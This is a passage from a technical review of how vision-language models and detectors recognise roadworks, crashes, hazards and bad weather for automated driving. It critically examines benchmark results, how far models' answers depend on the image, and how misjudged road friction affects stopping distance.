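| Berlin dataset of Wullrich and colleagues | Berlin | Barriers, cones, two types of panel |
| CODA | Boston, Singapore, Karlsruhe and several Chinese cities | 6 object types |
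| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 5 object types |
| Mapillary | Worldwide | 2 object types |
| Cityscapes | 27 cities in Germany | 1 object type |

Liao and colleagues also mention RoSA, a dataset that outlines construction areas on highways. Only ROADWork combines objects, sign text and paths, and its detailed sign labels are for American signs.

In the Berlin project, cones made up 68% of the objects in the relabelled US images, partly because a cone detector had selected many of those images. The Berlin images contained only 89 cones among more than 10,500 objects. German crews mostly use panels and barriers, and keep cones for short-lived incidents. A model that relies mainly on cones to recognise roadworks would miss many of the objects that mark them in Berlin.

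Some of what a detector learns about roadworks in one country transfers to others. Ghosh and colleagues' detector found roadworks in European and Asian pictures from Mapillary, although its main training images came from the US. The trained Grounding DINO scored an AP of 22.8 on the Mapillary work zones, up from 5.1 before training but well below its 37.9 on ROADWork. A developer entering a new country would therefore have a useful starting point but would still need local pictures.

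Road authorities can reduce the variation in roadworks themselves. Liu and colleagues note that, to help automated vehicles, the MUTCD now recommends placing signs consistently, putting more reflective material on cones and similar devices or spacing them more closely, and keeping markings continuous where lanes shift.

### Digital notices of roadworks

A car can also receive notice of roadworks before its cameras can detect them. In the US, road authorities publish work zones in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which includes lane states such as "closed" or "shift left". These notices can warn of a closure hidden by a bend, a lorry or fog, and they let a robotaxi company choose another route.

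Roadworks notices also make camera detections easier to interpret. Suppose a detector finds 90% of work-zone images and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. If roadworks appear in 0.4% of images, roughly the share that Ghosh and colleagues found in BDD100K, only 27% of its alarms are correct. If a reliable notice raises the chance of roadworks on a stretch of road to 50%, that figure rises to 99%, and the car can safely use a lower detection threshold and react earlier.

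Real notices can be much less reliable than this. Wullrich and colleagues compared their 11 sites with Berlin's official online map of roadworks. Two were missing, and none of the other nine entries matched the real location. Some were about half a block away, some did not show that a whole lane was closed, and others marked an entire motorway section without showing which part was affected. One site that the car recorded in November 2024 did not appear on the map until late April 2025. Different recording dates could explain some of the mismatches, but the researchers checked at least four sites against the map at the time of the drive.

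Emergency repairs are harder to handle because the crew may close the lane before anyone can publish a notice. Even a notice published on time goes out of date when the crew moves the cones to the next section. A correct entry of "shift left" also doesn't specify where the shift begins or how far left to go, so the car still has to find the path from what its sensors detect.

A notice should therefore make the car more alert to roadworks, but the absence of one should never make it discount cones it can see. A notice of a finished job shouldn't keep the car out of an open lane indefinitely. Liu and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch between the notice and the camera as a sign that the layout has changed. Cars could then report the change, which is the use Wullrich and colleagues propose for their detector. An error of 0.32 metres is far smaller than half a city block, and each passing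 car could update the entry on the same day.

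## How models recognise crashes and other temporary hazards

Unlike roadworks, crashes can't be announced in advance, so for the first few minutes an approaching car has only its own sensors to rely on. Crash scenes also have no standard layout of signs and cones. Both problems also apply to a tyre in the lane, a flooded underpass, a fire engine parked across two lanes or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

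### Three tasks with similar names

"Accident detection" can refer to any of three tasks, which need different evidence and call for different actions:

- Recognising a crash that has happened. The video shows the impact or the damaged vehicles, and the car should keep clear, stop or choose another route.
- Recognising a hazard now. Something ahead is dangerous although nothing has collided, and the car should brake or steer around it.
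- Predicting a crash. The video shows only the traffic before an impact, and the car should brake early or warn its driver.

A good result on one task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the others. *A Modular Zero-Shot Pipeline for Accident Detection, Localization, and Classification* (2026) describes an entry to a competition in which programs process traffic-camera videos to identify when a crash happened, where in the picture it happened, and which of five types it was. The entry finds the moment of impact by looking for unusual changes in pixel brightness from one frame to the next. This works after a crash has happened, but it doesn't warn approaching cars. The competition also requires a crash time for every video, so it doesn't test for false alarms in ordinary traffic.

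### Few examples, and short ones

Most drivers go years without a crash, so the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes, which total less than six hours of driving, are unlikely to include many. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, note that ordinary driving dominates the popular datasets, so a model can score well on them by always giving an answer such as "going ahead". Datasets built for unusual events also have few examples of each kind. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents 1,709 samples in 88 categories, an average of 19 per category.

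*VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), which adapts VLMs to dashcam clips of collisions and near-collisions, reports that many critical events last only 5 to 15 frames. At 30 frames per second, that is 0.17 to 0.5 seconds.

Many hazards are ambiguous in a single frame. A car stopped across a lane looks the same as one turning through it. An officer's raised arm could mean "stop" or be part of a wave. Warning lights flash, so a single frame may show them when they are off. If a lamp flashes exactly once a second and a model receives one frame per second, the lamp will appear always on or always off.

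### Recognising a crash on video

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tests models on weather and accidents using the same videos. Its Autonomous Winter Driving Benchmark (AWDB) has 509 dashcam-style clips in four categories: snow with a hazardous event, snow without one, a hazardous event without snow, and neither. People annotated each clip in a fixed, machine-readable format, with a free-text description of the scene, a section on the weather that includes a yes-or-no flag for winter conditions, and a section on any hazardous event.

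The researchers gave the clips to commercial and open VLMs at one and five frames per second. They checked whether the answers followed the format and named the right things in the scene, and how closely the descriptions resembled the human ones. The models detected winter weather with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, but accidents with an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.79.

The benchmark's published summary doesn't give the share of clips that show an accident, so an accuracy of 0.51 can't be equated with chance. If only a fifth of the clips showed one, always answering "no accident" would score 0.80, better than the best VLM. The gap between weather and accidents is still large, probably in part because snow on the ground is easy to recognise.

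Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap with a different design. Their benchmark, DVBench, has 4,000 five-second clips from SHRP 2, a US study that recorded more than a million hours of everyday driving in over 3,300 vehicles. Half the clips show normal driving, 40% show crashes and 10% show near-crashes. The researchers turned existing human annotations into about 10,000 multiple-choice questions that test 25 abilities, from naming the weather to deciding who was at fault.

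Vision-language models often favour answers in a particular position, such as the first option. DVBench therefore asks each question several times with the correct answer in a different position, and a model passes the question only if it is right every time. Random guessing among four options would pass 0.4% of the time. The best of 14 models passed 36.8% of the questions. The highest score with a single attempt per question was 46.0%.

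The next table gives the percentage of questions passed when the prompt also explained the driving terms. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Size | Weather, light and road surface | Type, trigger and severity of the event | Risks and hazards | Cause and fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2 | 76.7 | 7.8 | 44.3 | 27.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 70.0 | 3.9 | 37.5 | 9.1 |
| MiniCPM-V | 8 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 53.4 | 27.3 |
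| LLaVA-OneVision | 72 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 72 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 42.0 | 27.3 |

In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model did much better on events but no better on weather. A small model that identifies the weather well may therefore answer almost no questions correctly about a crash in the same clip. Judging by the steps between the percentages, there were only about 30 scored questions on weather and about 50 on events, so a ten-point difference between two models means little. But the difference between 7.8% and 41.2% on events is too large to be chance.

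DVBench is also harder than ordinary driving by design. The researchers removed questions that every model answered correctly and those that every model got wrong. The models could not tell whether the recording car had struck another from behind or had itself been struck.

These models date from 2024. After training on 2,880 questions from DVBench, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL raised its score from 25.1% to 36.0%, about level with the best model without this training, which is ten times its size. *AVD2* (2025) reports a larger gap between ChatGPT-4o and ADAPT, a specialised model. People who checked the models' written descriptions of accident videos from the same collection judged 55% of ChatGPT-4o's correct and 88% of ADAPT's. For advice on how to avoid the accident, the figures were 52.5% and 75.5%.

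Models also struggle with crash videos from fixed roadside cameras. In *CrashSight* (2026), eight VLMs described the scenes in such videos well but had trouble with the order of events and their causes.

### Recognising an obstacle or a signal

An earlier test, CODA-LM, covers unusual objects on the road. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, built it from 9,768 single images and kept 500 for the final comparison. A model has to describe everything in the scene that affects the car, then describe one object marked with a red rectangle and explain why it matters, and finally suggest how to drive. GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference text and grades it from 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled these grades to 100, but they are not percentages of correct answers.

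| Model | Whole scene | Marked objects, all | Traffic cones | People on foot or on two wheels | Other objects | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 66.1 | 40.6 | 53.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 27.4 |
| InternVL 1.5, 20 billion | 38.4 | 61.5 | 80.3 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 41.2 |
| CODA-VLM, 8 billion | 55.0 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 58.1 |

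CODA-VLM is the researchers' own model, trained on the other CODA-LM images. All four models did better on cones than on people or on "other objects", a group that includes animals and traffic islands. In one example, GPT-4V called a bollard a traffic cone. A driver would avoid both, but only a cone suggests a temporary closure.

GPT-4V also drafted the reference texts, which people then corrected, so its high scores for whole scenes and driving advice may partly reflect a style it shares with those texts. Otherwise, the automatic grading seems reasonable, since in a check on 50 samples GPT-4 ranked pairs of answers the same way people did in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the task.

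The red rectangle makes the test easier than driving because it shows the model where to look, while a car has to find the tyre in the lane before identifying it. When Chen and colleagues gave the position as coordinates in the text instead, GPT-4V's score for marked objects fell from 56.3 to 12.9.

There is much less evidence on floodwater, stopped emergency vehicles and people directing traffic. Neither CODA-LM nor DVBench reports a separate score for any of them, although flooded roads and hand signals have both led to safety recalls of robotaxis. Floodwater is difficult to recognise because a camera records its surface but not its depth. It reflects the sky much as a wet road does, and the useful clues are indirect, such as a disappearing kerb or a car with its wheels half under water. In the roadside-camera study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL, given a simple prompt, recognised none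 of the 18 flooded clips.

Recognising a stopped fire engine is probably the easy part. The car also has to work out that the vehicle is stationary, that its lights are flashing and that people may be walking around it. If someone is directing traffic, the car has to judge whether that person has the authority to do so, since it should obey a police officer's wave but not necessarily a bystander's.

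### Predicting a crash

Avena, Couto and Costa, in *Reading Risk*, tested whether a general image-text model could warn of a crash without any training on driving videos. They used MobileCLIP, a small relative of CLIP designed to run quickly. They wrote descriptions of safe driving, of mildly risky situations such as dense traffic and lane changes, and of accidents, in forms such as "a dashcam view of ...". As CLIP does, the model turns each frame's similarities to the descriptions into probabilities. The accident score is the sum for the accident descriptions:

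*P(accident) = Σ pᵢ, over all accident descriptions i*

The test videos are five-second clips from the Dashcam Accident Dataset. Of the 466 clips, 165 end in a collision, annotated at 4.5 seconds. Average precision (AP) measures how well the score separates these clips from the other 301. Random scores would give an AP of about 35%, the share of clips with a collision. The warning time is the average time between the alarm and the collision, counting only collisions the method predicted.

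| Method | Trained on accident videos | AP, % | Warning time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileCLIP, each frame separately | No | 48.6 | 2.40 |
| MobileCLIP, running average of image features | No | 50.9 | 2.31 |
| MobileCLIP, similarities averaged over recent frames | No | 49.7 | 2.52 |
| MobileCLIP, image features averaged over recent frames | No | 49.9 | 2.49 |
| DSA | Yes | 48.1 | 1.34 |
| AdaLEA | Yes | 52.3 | 3.43 |
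| DSTA | Yes | 56.1 | 3.66 |
| RARE | Yes | 62.2 | 2.51 |

The zero-shot score contains some information about danger, and it matches DSA, an early trained method. The warning time is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm at a random moment in the 4.5 seconds before the collision would give 2.25 seconds of warning on average.

Crashes are also far rarer in real traffic than in this test set. At a threshold where half of the alarms in the test are correct, the method raises an alarm 1.8 times as often on crash clips as on normal ones. If one in 10,000 five-second stretches of driving led to a crash, which is still far more than in real traffic, only about one alarm in 5,500 would be correct. The score could be one input to a larger system, but it is too unreliable to trigger the brakes by itself.

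The choice of descriptions may also matter. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a zero-shot test that compared each clip with a single sentence, "a car accident is happening". The AUC, the chance that a crash clip scores higher than a normal one, was 0.499, no better than guessing. The best trained version reached 0.672. Unlike the single sentence, Avena and colleagues' descriptions included safe and mildly risky driving, which gave the model something to compare an accident with, though the two studies also used different models and videos.

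### More frames and more pixels

In AWDB, five frames per second generally gave better-formatted answers and better descriptions than one, especially from open models. Awad and colleagues scored the descriptions with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which mostly measure shared wording, so higher scores don't establish that the models recognised more accidents. Five frames per second should still help somewhat, because an event lasting 0.17 to 0.5 seconds has an 83% to 100% chance of appearing in at least one frame, compared with 17% to 50% at one frame per second.

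Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, varied the input more systematically, giving more than 25 VLMs between one and ten frames of ordinary driving. They asked seven questions, such as whether the car was moving, turning or accelerating. The best model averaged 57%, while eight people scored between 54% and 65%. The models' accuracy was 31.5% higher in relative terms with three or four frames than with one, but more frames did not improve it further.

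Wider spacing also helped. Accuracy was 59.2% with frames one second apart and 50.7% with frames 0.2 seconds apart. Brusnicki and colleagues used four frames in both cases, so wider spacing let the model see three seconds of driving instead of 0.6. This is compatible with the AWDB result, because there the higher frame rate added frames within the same clip. A model needs a long enough stretch of driving to see that a vehicle has stopped, and closely spaced frames to catch an impact. Doing both takes many frames, which these models use poorly. To limit the number of frames, a simple program could look for sudden changes and send the VLM only the frames around them.

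Even with several frames, the models were poor at judging motion. Their F1 scores were 0.61 to 0.90 for traffic lights but only 0.07 to 0.25 for acceleration. People scored only 0.27 to 0.40 on acceleration, so some of the difficulty comes from the pictures or from the labels, which the researchers derived from written captions. The study included no crashes, so the settings that worked best in it may not work best for hazards.

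Resolution matters most for small objects. In the 1,920-pixel-wide camera image used earlier, a piece of debris 30 centimetres wide is about 12 pixels across at 66 metres, the dry braking distance from 108 km/h. Shrinking that image to the 336-pixel width LLaVA-1.5 works with would leave the debris about 2 pixels across. Some newer models keep more detail by cutting the image into tiles and processing each one at higher resolution.

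When Chen and colleagues added tiles to CODA-VLM, its score for whole scenes rose from 53.7 to 57.5 on 200 test images, while its score for driving advice hardly changed (61.2 and 61.8). Training on driving images had raised the whole-scene score far more, from 15.8 to 53.4. For the questions about ordinary driving, Brusnicki and colleagues recommend 720p video and say it achieves 95% of peak performance, although 1,280 by 720 pixels is not among the six sizes they list. Those questions cover the car's own motion, traffic lights and the shape of the road, so the results are little help in judging how many pixels a model needs to recognise a tyre.

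## Whether a model's answer depends on the image

Extra frames and pixels help only if the model's answer depends on them. A VLM receives a question with the image, and the question's wording often makes one answer more likely. A model asked "Should the driver slow down in this fog?" could answer "yes" without using the image, and if the road was foggy, a test would count that answer as correct. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure grounding, which is how much an answer depends on what the image shows.

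### Right answers without the image

A language prior is a model's tendency to give the answer that the wording of a question makes likely. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, illustrate it with bananas that are visibly not yellow. Asked for their colour, a VLM may still answer "yellow", because that is the usual answer in the text it learned from. The researchers measure this pull separately for each answer:

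*v(S) = KL(q ‖ p₀) − KL(q ‖ pₛ)*

- *q* is the model's set of answer probabilities when it receives only text.
- *pₛ* is the set when the model can use only *S*, a selection of words from the question and parts of the image.
- *p₀* is the set when it can use none of them.
- *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ.

If *v* is positive, the selection moves the answer towards the one the model would give from text alone. Averaging over many selections gives the contribution of each word and image part, and the researchers combine these into one score per answer. They tested nine VLMs on VLind-Bench-LP, a test of language priors. Accuracy was 96% for the tenth of answers with the lowest scores and 15% for the tenth with the highest. A language prior often gives the right answer in ordinary scenes, so it does most harm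 in unusual ones, such as when a police officer overrides a green light.

Some models also tend to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will do very well on questions where "yes" is correct and very badly on the rest. Overall accuracy hides this, but scoring the two groups of questions separately reveals it.

Patterns in a test set can also let a model answer without the image. In the DriveLM question set, the answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's next movement is "going straight". *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a counting task whose answer options had a fixed layout. In an extreme case from medicine, described in *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the questions from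 a chest X-ray test. On new questions from that test, it beat all the leading VLMs in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

### DriveBench

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, which tests how far models' answers about driving depend on the image. It uses 200 scenes from DriveLM, each with six camera images, selected to give a more even mix of answers. Its 1,261 questions cover how nearby objects are moving, what they will do next, what the car should do and how it will move.

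The researchers then made 15 corrupted copies of each scene. Five imitate excess brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain. The others imitate faults such as water on the lens, a failed camera, motion blur and transmission errors. In a final condition, the models received only black images. The 12 models were GPT-4o, nine general open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and two models trained for driving.

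Most of the models' scores barely changed when the images were corrupted. GPT-4o's average grade on planning questions was 75.8 out of 100 with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. People scored about a fifth lower on the multiple-choice questions when the images were corrupted, although they answered questions on only 15 of the 200 scenes.

Plain accuracy on the multiple-choice questions gives a more mixed picture. "Perception" here means judging how an object is moving, and "behaviour" means predicting the car's own movement. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

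| Model | Perception, clean image | Perception, black image | Behaviour, clean image | Behaviour, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
| Phi-3, 4.2 billion | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Phi-3.5, 4.2 billion | 56.5 | 58.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
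| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well on perception with a black image as with a real one. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have answered "going ahead" every time, which was right for half the questions. GPT-4o got more than half right even without an image, possibly because the questions name the camera and give the object's position in the image.

The other three models lost at least 20 points. Phi-3 and the larger Qwen2-VL fell below the 33% expected from random guessing, perhaps because they often declined to choose. If so, they scored low for giving the safest response to a black image. The behaviour results are weaker evidence, because several models were close to the 25% chance level even with the image and had little accuracy to lose.

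A more serious weakness is that GPT-3.5 assigned the grades out of 100 by comparing each answer with a reference text, without access to the image, so it could not check whether a truck mentioned in the answer was there. On multiple-choice perception questions, half the points were for the explanation, so a person who chose correctly but gave no explanation could get at most 50. Xie and colleagues also show how much the grade depends on the information given to the judge. One answer got 86 points when the judge had only the scoring rules, the reference and the answer, 65 when it also had the question, and 60 when it had a description of the object as well.

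A judge model can grade answers better if it receives the image. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026), another driving benchmark, instructs its judge to reject an answer that matches the reference but clearly lacks support in the image. The reference answers can also be at fault. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) argues that many reference answers in driving question sets cannot be inferred from the visual input alone. On such questions, a model that bases its answers on the image has no advantage over one that guesses.

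The choice of questions may also have inflated the scores models got without images. Xie and colleagues gave priority to questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, treating its success as a sign that the image contained enough information, but GPT-4o may have guessed some of those answers from the text.

Another of their experiments shows that a question's wording can strongly affect the answer. They kept the corrupted images but mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by referring to a "snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points for snow, 9 for fog and 13 for darkness, and some models replied that they could not determine the answer from such an image. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly named the type of weather or light corruption in 57% of cases, so it could often recognise poor visibility even though its ordinary answers did not reflect this.

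### Newer and larger models

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer or driving-specific models on images with artificial glare, fog, motion blur and patches of lens blur. On DrivingVQA, which takes its questions from French driving theory tests, fog changed each model's accuracy by about 2 points or less. On NuScenes-QA, which asks about the objects in the scene, glare lowered the accuracy of four of the five models by 5 to 13 points. The accuracy of Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, fell from 42% to 30%, but its calibration errors suggest that its average confidence stayed at about 92%.

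The difference between the two tests suggests that how much an answer relies on the image depends on the question as well as the model. A model can often answer a theory question from general knowledge, but it has to use the image to count the parked cars. So what a model has learned from text probably helps it more with a question about what to do in fog than with one about whether there is fog in the scene.

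Larger models can also score well without images. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six general and medical tests and gave the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. This includes lucky guesses, since a model with 60% accuracy on a test with four options per question would keep 42% of it by guessing at random. But accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told the models that there was no image and asked them to guess, so the models were doing more than ordinary guessing when the prompt implied that they had an image.

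### Six open models in bad weather

Gangisetty and colleagues tested six open models, each with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from the driver's point of view, such as "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" Of the 520 images, 248 are real ones from BDD100K, 72 are edited and 200 are from nuScenes. Each image has several questions, and each question is also reworded and negated, which gives 26,788 question-answer pairs.

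The weather part uses 108 real images: 26 rainy, 16 foggy, 25 snowy, 17 taken at night and 24 clear. BDD100K's validation set has only 13 images labelled "foggy", so at least three of the 16 foggy scenes apparently have another label. The study uses these labels to determine which answers are correct. The researchers recorded how often the model's answer changed on edited copies of the clear scenes.

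All figures in this table are percentages, and the rates of change from rewording follow from the published consistency scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct | Answers changed by weather edits | Answers changed by rewording | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream, 2 billion | 60.1 | 76.0 | 46.5 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 36.6 |
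| SmolVLM, 2.2 billion | 66.7 | 43.8 | 85.8 | 28.1 | 21.5 | 43.2 |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion | 66.7 | 67.8 | 65.8 | 39.3 | 19.1 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 76.2 | 72.8 | 79.0 | 34.2 | 13.2 | 73.4 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 75.8 | 85.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 12.9 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 78.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 44.2 |

The accuracy figures imply that "no" was correct for about 54% of the questions. Always answering "no" would have scored only 6 points less than Moondream. SmolVLM and PaliGemma had the same accuracy, but SmolVLM missed more than half of the cases where the correct answer was "yes". Missing a "yes" is the more dangerous error if "yes" means that the driver should slow down.

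All six models did better at night than in clear daylight. Moondream scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear scenes, probably because precautions such as headlights are usually right at night and a model that tends to answer "yes" recommends them in every scene. Gangisetty and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the other models, but the evidence for those is weaker. Darkness is also one of the easiest conditions to recognise, so a model that does rely on the image might show the same pattern.

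Negation caused more trouble than rewording. On negated questions, a model that always ignored the word "not" would score 100% minus its ordinary accuracy, or about 22% for LLaVA-OneVision. Its actual score of 44% is consistent with missing the "not" about 60% of the time and otherwise answering as well as usual. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 46% for InternVL3 and only 5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Some errors may arise because a plain "no" to "Should the driver not stop?" is ambiguous even between people, but Qwen2.5-VL's score suggests that most of the questions were clear enough to answer. Developers can avoid much of the problem by asking only positive questions.

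The study's second part covers junctions. On 140 BDD100K images, InternVL3 was the most accurate model, with 80.2%. On the nuScenes images, with questions about where objects are and what they will do, accuracy ranged from 36.2% to 78.8%. The separate scores for "yes" and "no" imply that "no" was the correct answer about three-quarters of the time. A program that always answered "no" would have scored about 75%, more than any model except Qwen2.5-VL.

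Gangisetty and colleagues also replaced the images with blanks. They describe the models' performance as strong, but the main text gives examples instead of accuracy figures. Models confidently recommended a manoeuvre in some examples and declined to answer in others. DriveBench therefore remains the better source of numbers on how models answer driving questions without images.

### Which answers should change with the weather

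On average, the weather edits changed 29% of answers. Gangisetty and colleagues treat low rates as a sign of weak grounding, but many answers should stay the same. Fog may be a reason to turn on the headlights, but it doesn't remove a traffic light from a junction. The rate of change depends on three quantities:

*rate of change = c·h + (1 − c)·f*

Here *c* is the share of questions whose correct answer changes with the weather, *h* is the share of those questions on which the model's answer changes, and *f* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer changes. If *c* is 30%, a perfect model will change 30% of its answers, the same rate as a model that changes 30% of its answers at random. Accuracy on the edited images would distinguish the two models.

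Rewording a question without changing its meaning should never change the answer, so it is a useful comparison. Moondream changed 20% of its answers after rewording but only 13% after the weather in the image was edited, which is stronger evidence of poor grounding than the 13% alone. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL changed their answers more than twice as often after a weather edit as after rewording, so the image clearly affected their answers, though the changes were not necessarily correct.

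Snow changed fewer answers (26%) than fog or rain (33% each), but this may partly reflect the quality of the edited images. Only the snow came from an image generator, and *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) found that several text-guided editing programs rendered snow as a change of style, without showing it build up on surfaces. If the snow in this test had the same fault, a model would have had less reason to change its answer.

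*SparseWAM* (2026), a paper on driving models, describes a stricter procedure in which two annotators inspected every edited image to check that the edit was complete, the road and other traffic were unchanged, and the result looked realistic. The test also includes edits that insert a pedestrian or remove the car ahead. These are easier to interpret than weather edits because a pedestrian in the car's path should nearly always change what the car does.

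The weather edits in Gangisetty and colleagues' study come from only 24 scenes, so a few unusual streets could shift the results. InternVL3's overall rate of 27.9% also cannot be an average of its rates for fog (30.9%), rain (31.5%) and snow (28.8%), because it is lower than all three. Differences of a few points between models are therefore not meaningful. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

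### Lost in the image encoder or ignored by the language model

A VLM can go wrong at different stages. An image encoder first turns the picture into vectors. A smaller network called a projector then converts these into a form the language model can process together with the question. The encoder may lose a detail, or the detail may reach the language model without affecting the answer.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, looked for the point of failure in five models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. They used the driving simulator CARLA to make sets of images that differed in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the numbers inside the model:

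*z = W·f + b*

Here *f* is the vector of numbers at one layer, *W* and *b* are values learned from labelled examples, and *z* contains the score for each possible answer. If the probe works on images from a simulated town it was not trained on, that layer contains the information in a simple form.

This table compares two models on objects 5 metres away. "Encoder" and "last layer" give the accuracy of a probe at the end of the image encoder and at the end of the language model, and "answer" gives the accuracy of the model's own reply, all in per cent:

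| Question | InternVL3.5: encoder | Last layer | Answer | Qwen3-VL: encoder | Last layer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a traffic barrel ahead? | 93.8 | 99.6 | 82.0 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How many barrels are there? | 73.8 | 96.1 | 74.2 | 87.0 | 97.6 | 88.0 |
| Which of the truck's indicators is on? | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 56.2 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 |
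| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 70.1 | 79.0 | 50.0 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 40.0 |

InternVL3.5 shows both kinds of failure. A probe at its last layer was right about the truck's indicator 99.9% of the time, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. The researchers call this a cognitive failure, because the information reached the last layer but did not produce the right word. On the pedestrian's direction, even the last-layer probe did little better than chance, which they call a perceptual failure.

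The low encoder scores for the indicator do not show that the encoder lost it, because these probes average over the whole image, which removes the difference between left and right. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the two sides separately, the encoders of some models retained enough information to identify the indicator at 5 metres. From 20 metres, too little remained for the language model to recover it. More generally, most of the loss caused by distance occurred in the encoder.

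DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving questions, had the same problem. It also scored 50% on the indicator, while the probe at its last layer scored 89%.

The probe may have an unfair advantage, because it learns from hundreds of labelled examples of each answer while the VLM answers zero-shot. It might also detect information that the model never uses. To test this second possibility, the researchers added the direction that a probe had learned for "no pedestrian" to the model's internal numbers while it described an image. In 94% to 100% of the valid cases, the pedestrian disappeared from the description and the rest stayed accurate, so the models do use this information. The same intervention failed in most of DriveFusionQA's valid counting cases.

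The study doesn't test whether a model recognises weather. The images are simulated, and the researchers avoided weather that would hide the objects and left out night scenes for most questions. Fog and darkness affect the whole picture, so an encoder may retain them more easily than a distant indicator. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) cites earlier findings that VLMs do significantly worse than their own image encoders at classifying images and estimating depth, which also suggests that information is lost after the encoder. A direct test could involve training a probe on Foggy Cityscapes, which shows the same streets with and without fog.

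The remedy depends on where the fault is. If the encoder loses a distant sign, higher resolution or a better encoder might recover it, but a better prompt cannot. If the encoder separates fog from clear air and the VLM still answers wrongly, a developer can attach a small classifier to the encoder and read the label from there. That would also be faster than generating an answer in words.

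## How a misread scene becomes a wrong manoeuvre

A correct fog label makes a car safer only if the planning software then sets a suitable speed and path. How much an error matters depends largely on the car's stopping distance.

### Stopping on a road the system has misread

The earlier braking formula left out reaction time, during which the car continues at full speed. Adding it gives the stopping distance:

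*d = v·t + v² / (2μg)*

Here *t* is the reaction time in seconds, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. These are the distances at 100 km/h with a one-second reaction and illustrative friction values:

| Road | Friction *μ* | Braking distance, m | Stopping distance, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 56 | 84 |
| Wet | 0.4 | 98 | 126 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 197 | 224 |

A computer can react faster than a person, but not by enough to make up for a wet road. Even with no delay, the car would still need 98 metres to stop in the wet, more than the 84 metres it needs in the dry with a one-second delay.

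Suppose the road is wet and fog limits the view to 60 metres. The highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is about 65 km/h. A system that mistakes the wet road for a dry one would calculate 82 km/h, but at that speed the car needs 88 metres to stop on the wet road. If a stationary lorry appeared 60 metres ahead, the car would hit it at about 53 km/h.

More generally, if the car starts braking at the last point where a stop seems possible, its speed at impact is

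*v·√(1 − μ/μₐ)*

where *μ* is the real friction and *μₐ* the friction that the system assumed. This comes to 65% of the original speed when the system mistakes a wet road for a dry one, and 85% when it mistakes snow for a dry road. The opposite error is much cheaper. Driving at 65 km/h instead of 82 adds just under two minutes to a 10-kilometre trip.

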